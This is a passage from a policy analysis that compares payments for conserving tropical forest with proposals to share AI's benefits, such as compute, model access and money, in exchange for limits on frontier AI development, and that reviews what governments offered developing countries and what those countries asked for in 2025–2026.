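Much of the decline also came before the agreement. Clearing had fallen from 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 12,900 in 2008. Juliano Assunção, Clarissa Gandour and Romero Rocha (2015) estimated that, after allowing for farm prices, Brazil's own conservation policies prevented 56% of the clearing that would otherwise have happened between 2005 and 2009.

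In a 2023 study, the same economists examined how much of this was due to law enforcement. Clouds sometimes hide new clearings from the satellites that alert inspectors, which makes enforcement weaker in some places for reasons unrelated to farming. The economists compared these places with others and found that enforcement reduced clearing and did not simply push it into neighbouring areas. Neither study tests the effect of Norway's money. The Amazon Fund has helped pay for environmental agencies, so the money may have sustained policies that Brazil had already adopted.

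In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that governed the fund, and Norway suspended its payments. Brazil cleared about 10,100 square kilometres of forest that year. This exceeded the updated baseline of about 8,100, so the year's result would have earned no payment under the formula anyway. Clearing rose to 13,000 square kilometres in 2021.

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva restarted the fund when he took office in January 2023, and Norway resumed its support. In November 2026 he said that Amazon deforestation had fallen by 71% since 2022, according to Exame's *Filantropia promete US$ 88 milhões ao fundo brasileiro de florestas na COP31* (2026). The rise and fall in deforestation followed changes of government in Brazil more closely than changes in Norwegian payments.

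### Norway's payments to Guyana

In 2009 Norway offered Guyana up to $250 million to keep its forest standing, at $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide emissions avoided. Guyana had cleared only about 0.03% of its forest a year, so it would have earned almost nothing if paid only for clearing less than before. The two governments later agreed to measure its clearing against a baseline of 0.275% a year, halfway between Guyana's past rate and a developing-country average of 0.52%. Guyana could therefore earn money even if it cleared more forest than before. To limit this, Norway would reduce the payment if clearing exceeded 0.056% and pay nothing at 0.1%.

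The best evidence that such payments reduced deforestation comes from Anand Roopsind, Brent Sohngen and Jodi Brandt (2019). They combined data from other countries to model how much tree cover Guyana would have lost without the agreement. Guyana lost 35% less between 2010 and 2015 than the model predicted, even though high gold prices were encouraging miners to clear land. The difference was equivalent to 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Tree cover loss increased after the payments ended.

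If Norway's full $250 million bought those 12.8 million tonnes, Norway paid about $20 a tonne, four times the official price. Much of the gap arose because the generous baseline credited Guyana for avoiding clearing that was never likely. The 12.8 million tonne estimate depends on how well the comparison countries represent Guyana, and it does not show whether miners moved across the border.

### The Tropical Forest Forever Facility

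Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility in November 2025 to pay countries every year for standing forest. Paying on this basis avoids disputes over what a country would otherwise have cleared, but the facility will also pay for remote forest that nobody was about to clear.

The facility aims to raise $25 billion from governments and philanthropies and $100 billion from private investors. It would invest the money in bonds and similar assets that earn more than it owes its investors, and give the difference to tropical countries, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP30 launches global forest finance facility amid indigenous rights concerns* (2025). Governments and philanthropies would take more of the risk, to attract private money. Countries would receive about $4 per hectare a year and pass at least 20% to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

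Paying $4 a hectare on the 900 million hectares that the Dutch government hopes the facility can help save would cost $3.6 billion a year. To cover that, a $125 billion fund would have to earn, after expenses, almost 3 percentage points more than it pays on average for its capital. Safe bonds seldom offer that margin, and riskier ones can default. Harstad doubts that the fund can pay both its investors and the forest countries, according to UA.News' *Netherlands pledges $500 million for tropical forest conservation*.

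By November 2026 the facility had pledges of $7.8 billion, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hope for World’s Forests and Their Defenders at COP31* (2026). Its interim target was $10 billion. Norway had pledged $3 billion, Brazil and Indonesia $1 billion each, the Netherlands up to $500 million and Britain £400 million. Foundations announced another $88 million. If private investors added four dollars for each dollar of the $7.8 billion, as planned, and the fund earned the same margin, it could pay about $1.1 billion a year. That is enough to pay $4 a hectare on 280 million hectares, or $1.25 a hectare on 900 million.

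Even the $7.8 billion is uncertain. Norway's contribution is a loan that the facility must repay by 2075. Carvalho and Sousa's *Norway pledges $3B for forest fund, with conditions* reports that Norway originally required at least $9.8 billion from other donors by 2026 and limited its own share to 20%. The other pledges total only about $4.8 billion. In Antalya, Norway said it was ready to provide up to 20% of the first $10 billion, according to UA.News' *Indonesia and Brazil pledge $1bn each to TFFF*, which would be at most $2 billion. The facility hopes to make its first payments in 2027, but in mid-November 2026 it had not yet established its investment fund in Luxembourg.

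Protecting one forest can also shift clearing to another, as the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, warned at the launch. Wide membership would help, and the 34 forest countries that had endorsed the facility by then have more than 90% of the tropical forest in developing countries. But farmers could still move into savannas that the facility does not cover.

### What $4 a hectare can change

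The facility will use satellites to check for clearing and fire damage, and reduce payments accordingly. Under the design published before the launch, a country would lose the payment for at least 100 hectares for each hectare it cleared. At $4 per hectare a year, clearing one hectare would cost the country at least $400 that year, plus $4 every year afterwards.

Cattle on cleared Amazon land typically earn tens of dollars per hectare a year, and soy can earn a few hundred. The table compares illustrative profits with the forest payments, valuing future income at a 10% discount rate:

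| | Value today, US$ per hectare |
|---|---|
| Losing $4 a year, with no extra deduction | 40 |
| Cattle on poor pasture, earning $30 a year | 300 |
| Losing $4 a year, plus the $400 deduction | 440 |
| Cattle on better pasture, earning $80 a year | 800 |
| Norway's price for an avoided hectare in Brazil | 1,835 |
| Soy, earning $300 a year | 3,000 |

Most of the incentive to leave forest standing comes from the deduction. With it, the payment exceeds the profit from poor pasture but not from better pasture or soy. The payment would also do little to stop people from clearing land to sell it at a higher price.

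However, the facility pays governments, while ranchers and farmers decide whether to clear the forest. A government that collects a fifth of farm profits in tax would get only $160 from the better pasture and $600 from the soy. Losing $440 could therefore persuade a finance ministry to fund more forest inspectors, even when the same loss would not stop a farmer from clearing. Ministers would still have to weigh the money against exports, jobs and farmers' votes.

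A payment of $4 a hectare each year is far too small to compete with oil. Yasuní National Park covers about 982,000 hectares, according to Acosta, Gudynas and colleagues, so it would earn Ecuador $3.9 million a year. Ecuador had asked for about $350 million a year to leave the oil in the ground. If drilling cleared 1,000 hectares of the park, the deduction would be only $400,000.

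## What proposals for AI benefit sharing offer and ask in return

Ecuador wanted money in return for leaving its oil in the ground, because money could replace most of what the oil would have provided. A country that accepts limits on frontier AI may want something else, such as computing power or access to the systems that other countries build. Researchers have proposed several ways to offer these in exchange for restraint. The proposals are still drafts and sketches, and none is being negotiated as a treaty. They differ on whether the limits would also apply to the countries making the offer.

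### Three things to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides benefit sharing into three forms: sharing the resources used to develop AI, sharing access to finished AI systems, and sharing the money earned from AI.

Development resources include compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train a model. Governments could pool compute and allocate it to researchers, much as European governments pool money for particle physics at CERN, or they could subsidise developers in poorer countries. A provider can ship chips to the recipient or offer cloud access to chips in a data centre. Cloud access makes it easier to attach conditions, because the provider can increase, reduce or end access at any time and can look for signs that someone is training a prohibited model. Shipped chips are much harder to take back, but they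 last only a few years, so the recipient still depends on its supplier for replacements.

Access to an AI model can mean an app, a download or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model on the company's computers. A company can monitor an API or switch it off, but it can't recall a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, once it has published them. Cost also limits access. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average monthly income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, but customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price.

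Companies or governments could also share money. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, an AI company would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of the world's economic output. A public body could also buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to other countries. Governments could tax AI profits and give more aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

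| Benefit | How it arrives | How the provider can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Delivery to the recipient | Refuse to sell replacements |
| Cloud compute | Free or cheap use over the internet | Close the account |
| Skills and training methods | Courses, research grants, published code | Impossible, though trained people may emigrate |
| AI systems run by the provider | App or API | Switch off or slow down access |
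| Published model weights | Download | Impossible, though the provider can stop publishing newer ones |
| Money | Grants, cash transfers or dividends | Stop the next payment |

A country has more reason to keep its side of a bargain if the provider can easily withdraw the benefit. But that also makes the benefit worth less to the country, which can't safely rely on it to run its hospitals or tax office.

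The value of each benefit also depends on what the recipient already has. Compute is of little use without engineers and data, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. Similarly, North Korea's grid was inadequate for the reactors it was promised. GovAI, the research centre that published the study by Dennis and colleagues, considers access to AI relatively easy to share and money the most flexible benefit for recipients. But money alone may not give a country any part in developing AI.

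### Sharing for development and sharing for restraint

Much of what people call benefit sharing requires no restraint from recipients. Dennis and colleagues describe efforts to help poorer countries grow their economies and develop and regulate AI themselves. They suggest starting with internet connections and narrow applications for health care or farming, which carry little risk. Governments can also share AI to advance their foreign policy, for example by rewarding countries that follow common safety rules.

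Help counts toward T, the payment in the acceptance condition, only if the recipient would lose it by beginning a prohibited training run. An undersea internet cable would stay in place whatever the recipient did, so it doesn't count. Much of the IAEA's technical help wouldn't count either, because countries could get it without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Some conditions have little to do with safety. Dennis and colleagues warn that a provider might require a country to use only the provider's cloud service, or forbid it from developing competing models. An exclusive cloud contract mainly protects the provider's sales, but a ban on competing models could protect sales, safety or both, and the recipient may find it hard to tell which.

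They also describe how a government can create leverage by restricting exports of a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offering to lift the restriction for countries that sign an agreement. Suppose Veldia could have bought AI chips worth 4 to it on the open market. Export controls remove that benefit, and the agreement restores it. This gives Veldia a reason to sign but doesn't compensate it for anything else the agreement requires. In the acceptance condition, the restored access therefore belongs in S, the penalty avoided, and not in T.

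### Six proposed exchanges

The proposals involve two kinds of restriction. A *non-proliferation* agreement keeps a technology from spreading to more countries or groups but doesn't restrict those that already have it. A *general limit* applies to both.

Three proposals for sharing AI benefits aim mainly at non-proliferation. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) and Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) propose that the United States share AI benefits with other countries in return for their cooperation. Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement (2025) would let countries import advanced chips only if they regulated frontier AI properly.

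In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed earlier proposals and recommended a conditional treaty, under which auditors could pause development they judged too dangerous.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest limit. Its draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide, possibly for decades. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop this progress.

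| Proposal | Who provides and who receives | Offer | What recipients give up | How others check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | US-led coalition to its members | A share of AI's benefits | Unregulated frontier development | National regulation |
| Strategic benefit sharing (Justen) | United States to allies and rivals | Money, monitored AI access, protection, a say in decisions | Depends on the deal, up to a country's own advanced AI programme | International or mutual inspection, controls in chips |
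| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip exporters to approved countries | Advanced chips | Unregulated frontier development | An international agency certifies national rules |
| MAGIC | Consortium to its members | A share of the consortium's benefits | All advanced development outside the consortium | Members enforce a worldwide moratorium |
| Conditional treaty | Members to one another | Lower shared risk | Large-scale training without oversight | Audits by a network of AI safety institutes |
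| Draft superintelligence agreement | US–China coalition to its members | Monitored chips, existing AI, safe applications | Large-scale training and some research | Inspectors, chip tracking, intelligence agencies |

### Proposals to stop dangerous AI from spreading

Under Chips for Peace, members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems and keep high-risk models away from countries outside the coalition. Justen quotes O'Keefe's aim that the shared benefits should "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". These burdens are closer to incremental costs than to forgone benefits. If a country's developers spent $20 million on safety tests, a $20 million payment would cover that burden, but not what the country lost if regulators blocked its best model.

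Justen describes several trades the US government could make, but doesn't settle on one treaty. Allies might get monitored access to the best American models in exchange for stopping the spread of AI weapons. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might get money and protection in return for securing the supply of chips and tightening controls on exports to rivals. A rival might get AI tools useful mainly for defence, in exchange for stopping some high-risk development and not stealing American models.

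The United States could limit the danger by choosing what to share. It could offer specialised models instead of general ones, or models one to three generations behind its best. It could let a country run existing models on American chips without letting it train new ones. Each restriction makes sharing safer for the United States but reduces T.

For this reason, Justen distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Cheap access to an older model might persuade a country to adopt safety rules, but not to give up its own advanced AI programme. For that, the United States might have to share important technology, military capabilities or control over how its most advanced systems are used. Similarly, Ukraine received fuel and help dismantling its nuclear weapons, but nothing that could replace them as a deterrent.

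Justen also suggests exchanging concessions in small, reversible steps. China, for example, might halt its most advanced AI work without dismantling its programme, so that it could restart if the United States broke its promises. North Korea's freeze was reversible in the same way. Each side might also give a third party something valuable that it would lose if it cheated.

Belfield's proposal sets a much simpler condition. An international agency would certify that a country regulates frontier AI to an agreed standard, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. A developing country could therefore keep its access to chips by passing and enforcing a law, without closing anything. Complying would be fairly easy for a country with no frontier developers, although it would still need qualified regulators.

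### Proposals to limit everyone

The MAGIC proposal would stop advanced AI development everywhere except in one secure, jointly run institution. Companies and governments could still make specialised AI, and the consortium would distribute the benefits of its own work among its members. Like the United States and China, a developing country would give up the right to build frontier systems. It would still gain from progress if the consortium kept its promise to share.

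The conditional treaty would allow more. Developers could train models above a threshold of computing power, but only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models, the developers' security and their management, and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Unless they did, a developing country would lose only the freedom to train very large models without supervision.

Scher and colleagues would set fixed limits from the start on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because they think nobody can reliably predict when a larger model will become dangerous.

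| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions |
| Further training of older models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of large groups of chips |
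| Research on specific applications, such as medicine | Allowed |
| Research on better general-purpose AI or AI chips | Supervised or banned |

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more computation than the upper limit, and members could keep using them. One of these, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit.

The ban would also affect countries far from the frontier. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed and price per chip, 1,000 chips would take about 12 days and cost around $31 million. Many developing countries could afford that, so the ban would take away a realistic option.

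### What the draft agreement offers members

Members could keep their AI chips and continue running existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors, although private owners could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the upper limit.

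Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but each sale of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of the Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China. A developing country that hoped to build its own chip industry would therefore need the consent of both. The council could also cap the number of chips produced each year.

Members might be limited to smaller training runs over time. Each year, developers have needed about a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same level of capability. If research continued at that pace despite the restrictions, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 81 in four years to keep the same capabilities off limits. The ban would then start at about 1.2 × 10²² operations, close to the level that initially needs no approval. The research restrictions are meant to prevent this.

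The draft agreement offers incentives, but no payments like those from the ozone fund. The council's members would pay for the coalition's regular budget, so smaller countries would not have to fund it. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join once the two powers agree and other countries understand the risks. They mention security and access to AI infrastructure as further incentives, and sanctions for countries that still refuse.

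### How the draft agreement treats non-members

Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They could buy other advanced chips only with the coalition's authorisation. At first they could still rent monitored chips in member countries and use AI models through APIs, but Scher and colleagues say members could end this access too if necessary.

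Unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose. Members could respond to credible evidence of such training with sanctions or visa bans and, as a last resort, could sabotage computers, seize chips or attack data centres. Members that broke the rules could face the same measures.

Scher and colleagues call the ability to make and own chips without provoking such a response "a positive incentive" to join. Most countries can already buy many AI chips, however, so the agreement would mostly spare them a penalty for staying out rather than give them a new benefit. China is a partial exception because the United States restricts its access to the best chips. Normal chip trade between members would give China access it does not now have.

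### Safe access for developing countries

The Oxford-led *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) starts from the needs of developing countries. It defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

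Adan and colleagues' main addition is to make non-proliferation a part of benefit sharing, alongside money and technology. Dennis and colleagues treat the spread of dangerous capabilities mostly as a risk that providers must manage when they share AI. Under Adan and colleagues' approach, a plan would be incomplete if it widened access without preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading, or if it only restricted access.

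The proposals also set out what developing countries need before they can benefit. These requirements could help avoid sending chips to places with no engineers to use them. But richer countries could also use the requirements to justify delay, by saying that a country isn't ready. Capacity building would reduce that risk if providers paid for it early enough.

A provider can sometimes give a country safe access to AI without a treaty limiting what that country develops. It could offer a specialised model for diagnosing crop diseases, or a general model through a monitored API, and manage the risk through its own controls. If the recipient gives up nothing in return, this would be useful development aid, but it would not by itself secure restraint on frontier AI.

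### What the proposals take from older treaties

O'Keefe's Chips for Peace plan takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Dennis and colleagues say that similar "grand bargains" have succeeded in other fields. In the nuclear case, however, joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty brought countries little extra technology, and civilian help may have encouraged some weapons programmes. O'Keefe tries to avoid the second problem by pairing benefits with regulation and controls on dangerous models.

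Belfield models his plans on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His agreement sets the same kind of condition as Canada's reactor sale to South Korea. Advanced chips suit this approach because a few companies dominate their production. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. But exporters would have to resist making exceptions for large customers, like the one nuclear exporters made for India in 2008.

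Justen's main example is the Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. The plan shows that a government can serve its own interests by helping others, but it did not pay countries to give up a technology. Justen's model for checking compliance is IAEA inspections. MAGIC most resembles the Baruch Plan, an American proposal from 1946, never adopted, to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority.

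Scher and colleagues borrow most heavily from nuclear agreements. Their preamble follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty in promising access to a technology's safe benefits, and the chip inspections they propose resemble IAEA safeguards. They say their Executive Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the board has 35 members and the council would start with two, each with a veto.

They cite the Montreal Protocol only to show that the United States has changed its domestic law to carry out a treaty. Their ban on selling chips to non-members works much like the protocol's trade restrictions. But they leave out the protocol's fund and the equal say in running it, which helped bring in China and India.

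### What each kind of limit asks of developing countries

Suppose better AI would bring a country 10 units of benefit over ten years, 9 from systems it imports and 1 from frontier models it trains itself. Under a non-proliferation agreement, it gives up the 1 unit from training its own models. The leading countries keep improving their systems, so it can still receive the other 9, and they can compensate it with cheaper or earlier access. In return, it becomes more dependent on them.

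Under a general limit like the draft agreement, the country loses all 10, because nobody builds the better systems. But it would lose 9 of the 10 as soon as the leaders stopped, whether or not it signed, just as an oil exporter loses sales when its customers switch to solar power. So only the remaining 1 counts towards F, the benefit it forgoes by joining.

The country could therefore lose much more from living under a general limit than from agreeing to join it. Its government might reasonably ask for compensation for the whole 10, minus what it gains from lower risk, while the leaders would need to offer only enough to cover the 1. The leaders would also have no new frontier systems to share, so they would have to offer money, chips or existing AI.

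MAGIC falls between these cases. The country would give up its own frontier development but could still receive the 9 through the consortium. Under the conditional treaty, the country could keep most of the 10 until auditors ordered a pause. It would then lose as much as it would under a general limit.

A general limit has the advantage of holding the leaders to the same training rules as everyone else, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty never did for nuclear weapons. But the United States and China would still start ahead under the draft agreement, because they would keep their existing models, most of the world's AI chips and their vetoes over what other members could train. A country that had expected to catch up would therefore give up more than the figures above suggest, and would have more reason to hold out for a better offer.

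## What governments offer on AI today and what developing countries want

Governments and companies already offer developing countries AI training, finance and ready-made systems. The best-documented offers of 2025 and 2026 come with commercial, diplomatic or administrative terms and barely mention limits on frontier development. These offers are therefore better evidence of what developing countries want than of what those countries would give up to get it.

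### The proposed UN fund

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI "to put a floor under the AI divide". Wendy Hall, a member of the body, warned that without a fund the world risked repeating what had happened with climate change, according to Inquirer's *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*.

The UN secretary-general's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests starting a fund with $1–3 billion. It sorts countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable internet and few AI experts to those that train their own large models. The fund would start with the lowest tier and try to move a group of countries up one tier within two to four years. Each country would get basic skills, computing power, data and models, and help with a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of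 UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

Most of the first recipients would be among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the fund split its money evenly among all 92, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. At 2025 prices, $33 million would buy about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips and leave almost nothing for electricity or engineers. The report suggests that the poorest countries start with a little local computing power and rent the rest through the cloud.

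This fund would rely entirely on voluntary contributions, unlike the ozone fund. Technology companies could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of their transactions, but raising $1 billion this way would require $2–10 trillion in transactions. Creditors could also cancel some of a country's debt if the country invested the same amount in AI.

Some grants would depend on results, as they do at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. For AI, the results would be milestones in building capacity. This reverses the ozone fund's conditions, because a country would earn its next payment by developing more AI. The highest tier is defined by the ability to train large models, which most proposals for restraint would restrict.

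In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, put the fund's target at $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, UN India reports. The South Centre is a research and policy organisation set up by developing countries. In July its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) was still calling on governments to establish the "proposed" fund. But a UN-backed network for AI capacity building started work that month, according to *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*.

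### The meetings in Delhi and Geneva

Guterres made his appeal at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said the future of AI could not be left to a handful of countries or "the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

Before the summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) urged India to use the meeting for more specific promises. The paper proposed a shared public store of models, data and software connections, which countries could adapt for health, farming and schools. India could host the first hub on its national supercomputers, give partner countries free computing time and train their officials. The paper called for safety standards from the start and licences that discourage dangerous uses. It did not propose that recipients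 stop training models.

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6–7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The summary records calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, but commits nobody to pay for it. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and governments have not yet agreed to hold any after that.

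The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. In principle, this leaves room for a trade in which those who care most about safety pay for capacity building. But governments could rank capacity building first and still be unwilling to accept any limit in exchange for it.

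### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Brazil and ten African countries, though Brazil is not on Xinhua's partial list.

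China's president, Xi Jinping, described the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Renmin University of China (2026) reports that he also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If 100 countries shared these equally, each would get ten places a year. China would also open AI cooperation centres with regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to its AI system for weather warnings. China's planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security.

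These offers were only a few months old in late 2026, and their stated purpose is to help countries develop AI faster. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) says that WAICO will support Global South countries in "accelerating AI development" and will be open to every country. It also asks the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and add safeguards to their models, but it does not make help for other countries conditional on such caution.

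### American exports and the June cut-off

The United States mainly offers to sell AI to other countries. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to combine infrastructure, software and models into complete systems for allies and partners, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

A second initiative, Pax Silica, is meant to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by late June 2026, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. Its declaration is non-binding and covers cooperation on supply chains. The State Department has offered to fund three projects for $1–50 million each, up to $150 million in total. The first is a pilot to speed shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports.

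On 12 June 2026 the US government extended its export controls to two AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, made by the American company Anthropic. The controls had until then mostly covered chips and other hardware, DW reports. The order blocked access by foreign governments, companies and individuals, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called American policy "volatile".

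The cut-off resulted from a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over whether Fable 5 was safe to release. It lasted less than three weeks, but it showed foreign customers that they could lose access without having done anything wrong. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the government's willingness to remove America's best models "from all foreign use" had made the export strategy irrelevant.

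A country that can lose its access anyway has less reason to keep a promise about limits.

### Other suppliers and companies

The United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI projects in Africa in November 2025. About a tenth was in use a year later, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The money finances Emirati exporters and can include loans to African governments that buy from them, so, like many climate loans, it is worth much less to a recipient than its face value.

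African governments also announced a $60 billion fund of their own, which they agreed on at a summit in early 2025. But the UN's financing report warned that several of that year's announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. It also calculated that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get no help even if the fund covered the whole continent.

Business groups told the Geneva meeting that companies were already investing to widen access. In AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), they asked governments for supportive policies to help close gaps in infrastructure and skills. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic sit with heads of state on a new AI for Good Global Commission, whose priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

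| Offer | Size | Progress by late 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fund | $1–3 billion | Proposed | Milestones in building AI capacity |
| Chinese training | 5,000 places over five years | Announced in July 2026 | None reported |
| WAICO | No sum announced | 29 countries have signed | Membership, open to all |
| American AI exports | Depends on sales | Disrupted by the June cut-off | Purchase, subject to US export controls |
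| Pax Silica projects | $3–150 million | Call for applications in July 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains |
| UAE finance for Africa | $1 billion | About 10% in use | Purchases from Emirati firms |

The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from the COP31 climate conference, recognises that developing countries need finance, data, computing capacity and skills to use AI against climate change. The pledge is voluntary and creates "no new obligations" for the countries that would provide or receive this help.

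### What developing countries ask for

The Group of 77 (G77) is the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN, and usually speaks together with China. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered by Uruguay in Geneva, the G77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group wants money, computing capacity, data, energy, skills and technology transfer. It also wants lasting help for universities, research centres and regulators, not just isolated training courses.

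Much of this matches current offers, but the G77 also wants "the capacity to shape technology", which most suppliers do not offer. It says the next divide will be about this capacity, which includes developing, adapting and governing technology. It also insists on respect for "policy space", a country's freedom to choose its own laws and industrial strategy. An account on an American company's system would provide access but very little capacity to shape the technology, and a ban on training large models would take some of that capacity away.

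The G77 calls the UN the most legitimate forum for AI and wants its member states to stay at the centre of decisions. The ozone fund's committee, split evenly between developed and developing countries, would come much closer to this than the draft superintelligence agreement, which would give the United States and China vetoes.

The statement neither offers to accept limits on AI development nor refuses them. It comes closest to describing an exchange where it endorses safety, transparency and human oversight and says these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries can apply them. This is closer to a request to cover incremental costs than to a claim for forgone benefits.

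Data gives developing countries something else to trade. The South Centre wants governments to treat the data used to train AI as a sovereign resource, so that each country controls how others collect its data and gets a share of the earnings. A government could then sell access to its hospital records or recordings of local languages without giving up any technology. But *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that countries that supplied genetic material for medical research usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products.

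### Countries that want to build and countries that want to use

The G77's joint position covers countries with very different interests. China has about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and builds frontier models, while many of the other countries sharing this position have no AI strategy. "Policy space" protects an existing industry in China, but for those countries it mainly protects the option to develop one later.

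Most developing countries are far from training a frontier model. The UN's financing report recommends that countries with few resources adapt open models that others have trained. Nigeria's N-ATLAS, an open model for several languages, is useful locally without having to match the best American models.

The computation involved in such work is small. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters and each token, or piece of text, it learns from. To adapt a model with 8 billion parameters using 1 billion tokens of local text, a developer would need

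6 × 8 billion × 1 billion ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

This is about one two-hundredth of the level at which the draft superintelligence agreement would require approval. Even under the strictest proposal, a country that wanted only to adapt existing models could still do so, provided it could get the chips and the models.

The UN's scientific panel on AI reached a similar view in November 2026. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries can build AI capacity without developing frontier models, and that systems built for specific tasks in health and farming have already brought documented benefits. General systems often perform worse in less widely used languages, and users can get around their safety protections more easily in some of these languages. Access to a better English-language model would not solve either problem.

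Katya Klinova, who works on AI for development at the UN, argues that access to AI alone may do little for the poorest economies. Many of their people work in small shops, street trading and other informal services, where low productivity holds back growth. She doubts that systems based on language models would make a decisive difference there, and wants more investment in AI designed with these communities for their own problems. If she is right, many developing countries would lose little from a limit on general-purpose frontier models, and suppliers could offer them useful AI that carries much less risk.

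She also considers the possibility that AI will soon do nearly all economically valuable work. The same country would then need access to those systems and a share of the wealth they create, and it would lose far more from a worldwide limit. A government deciding today what to ask for has to guess which of these futures will happen.

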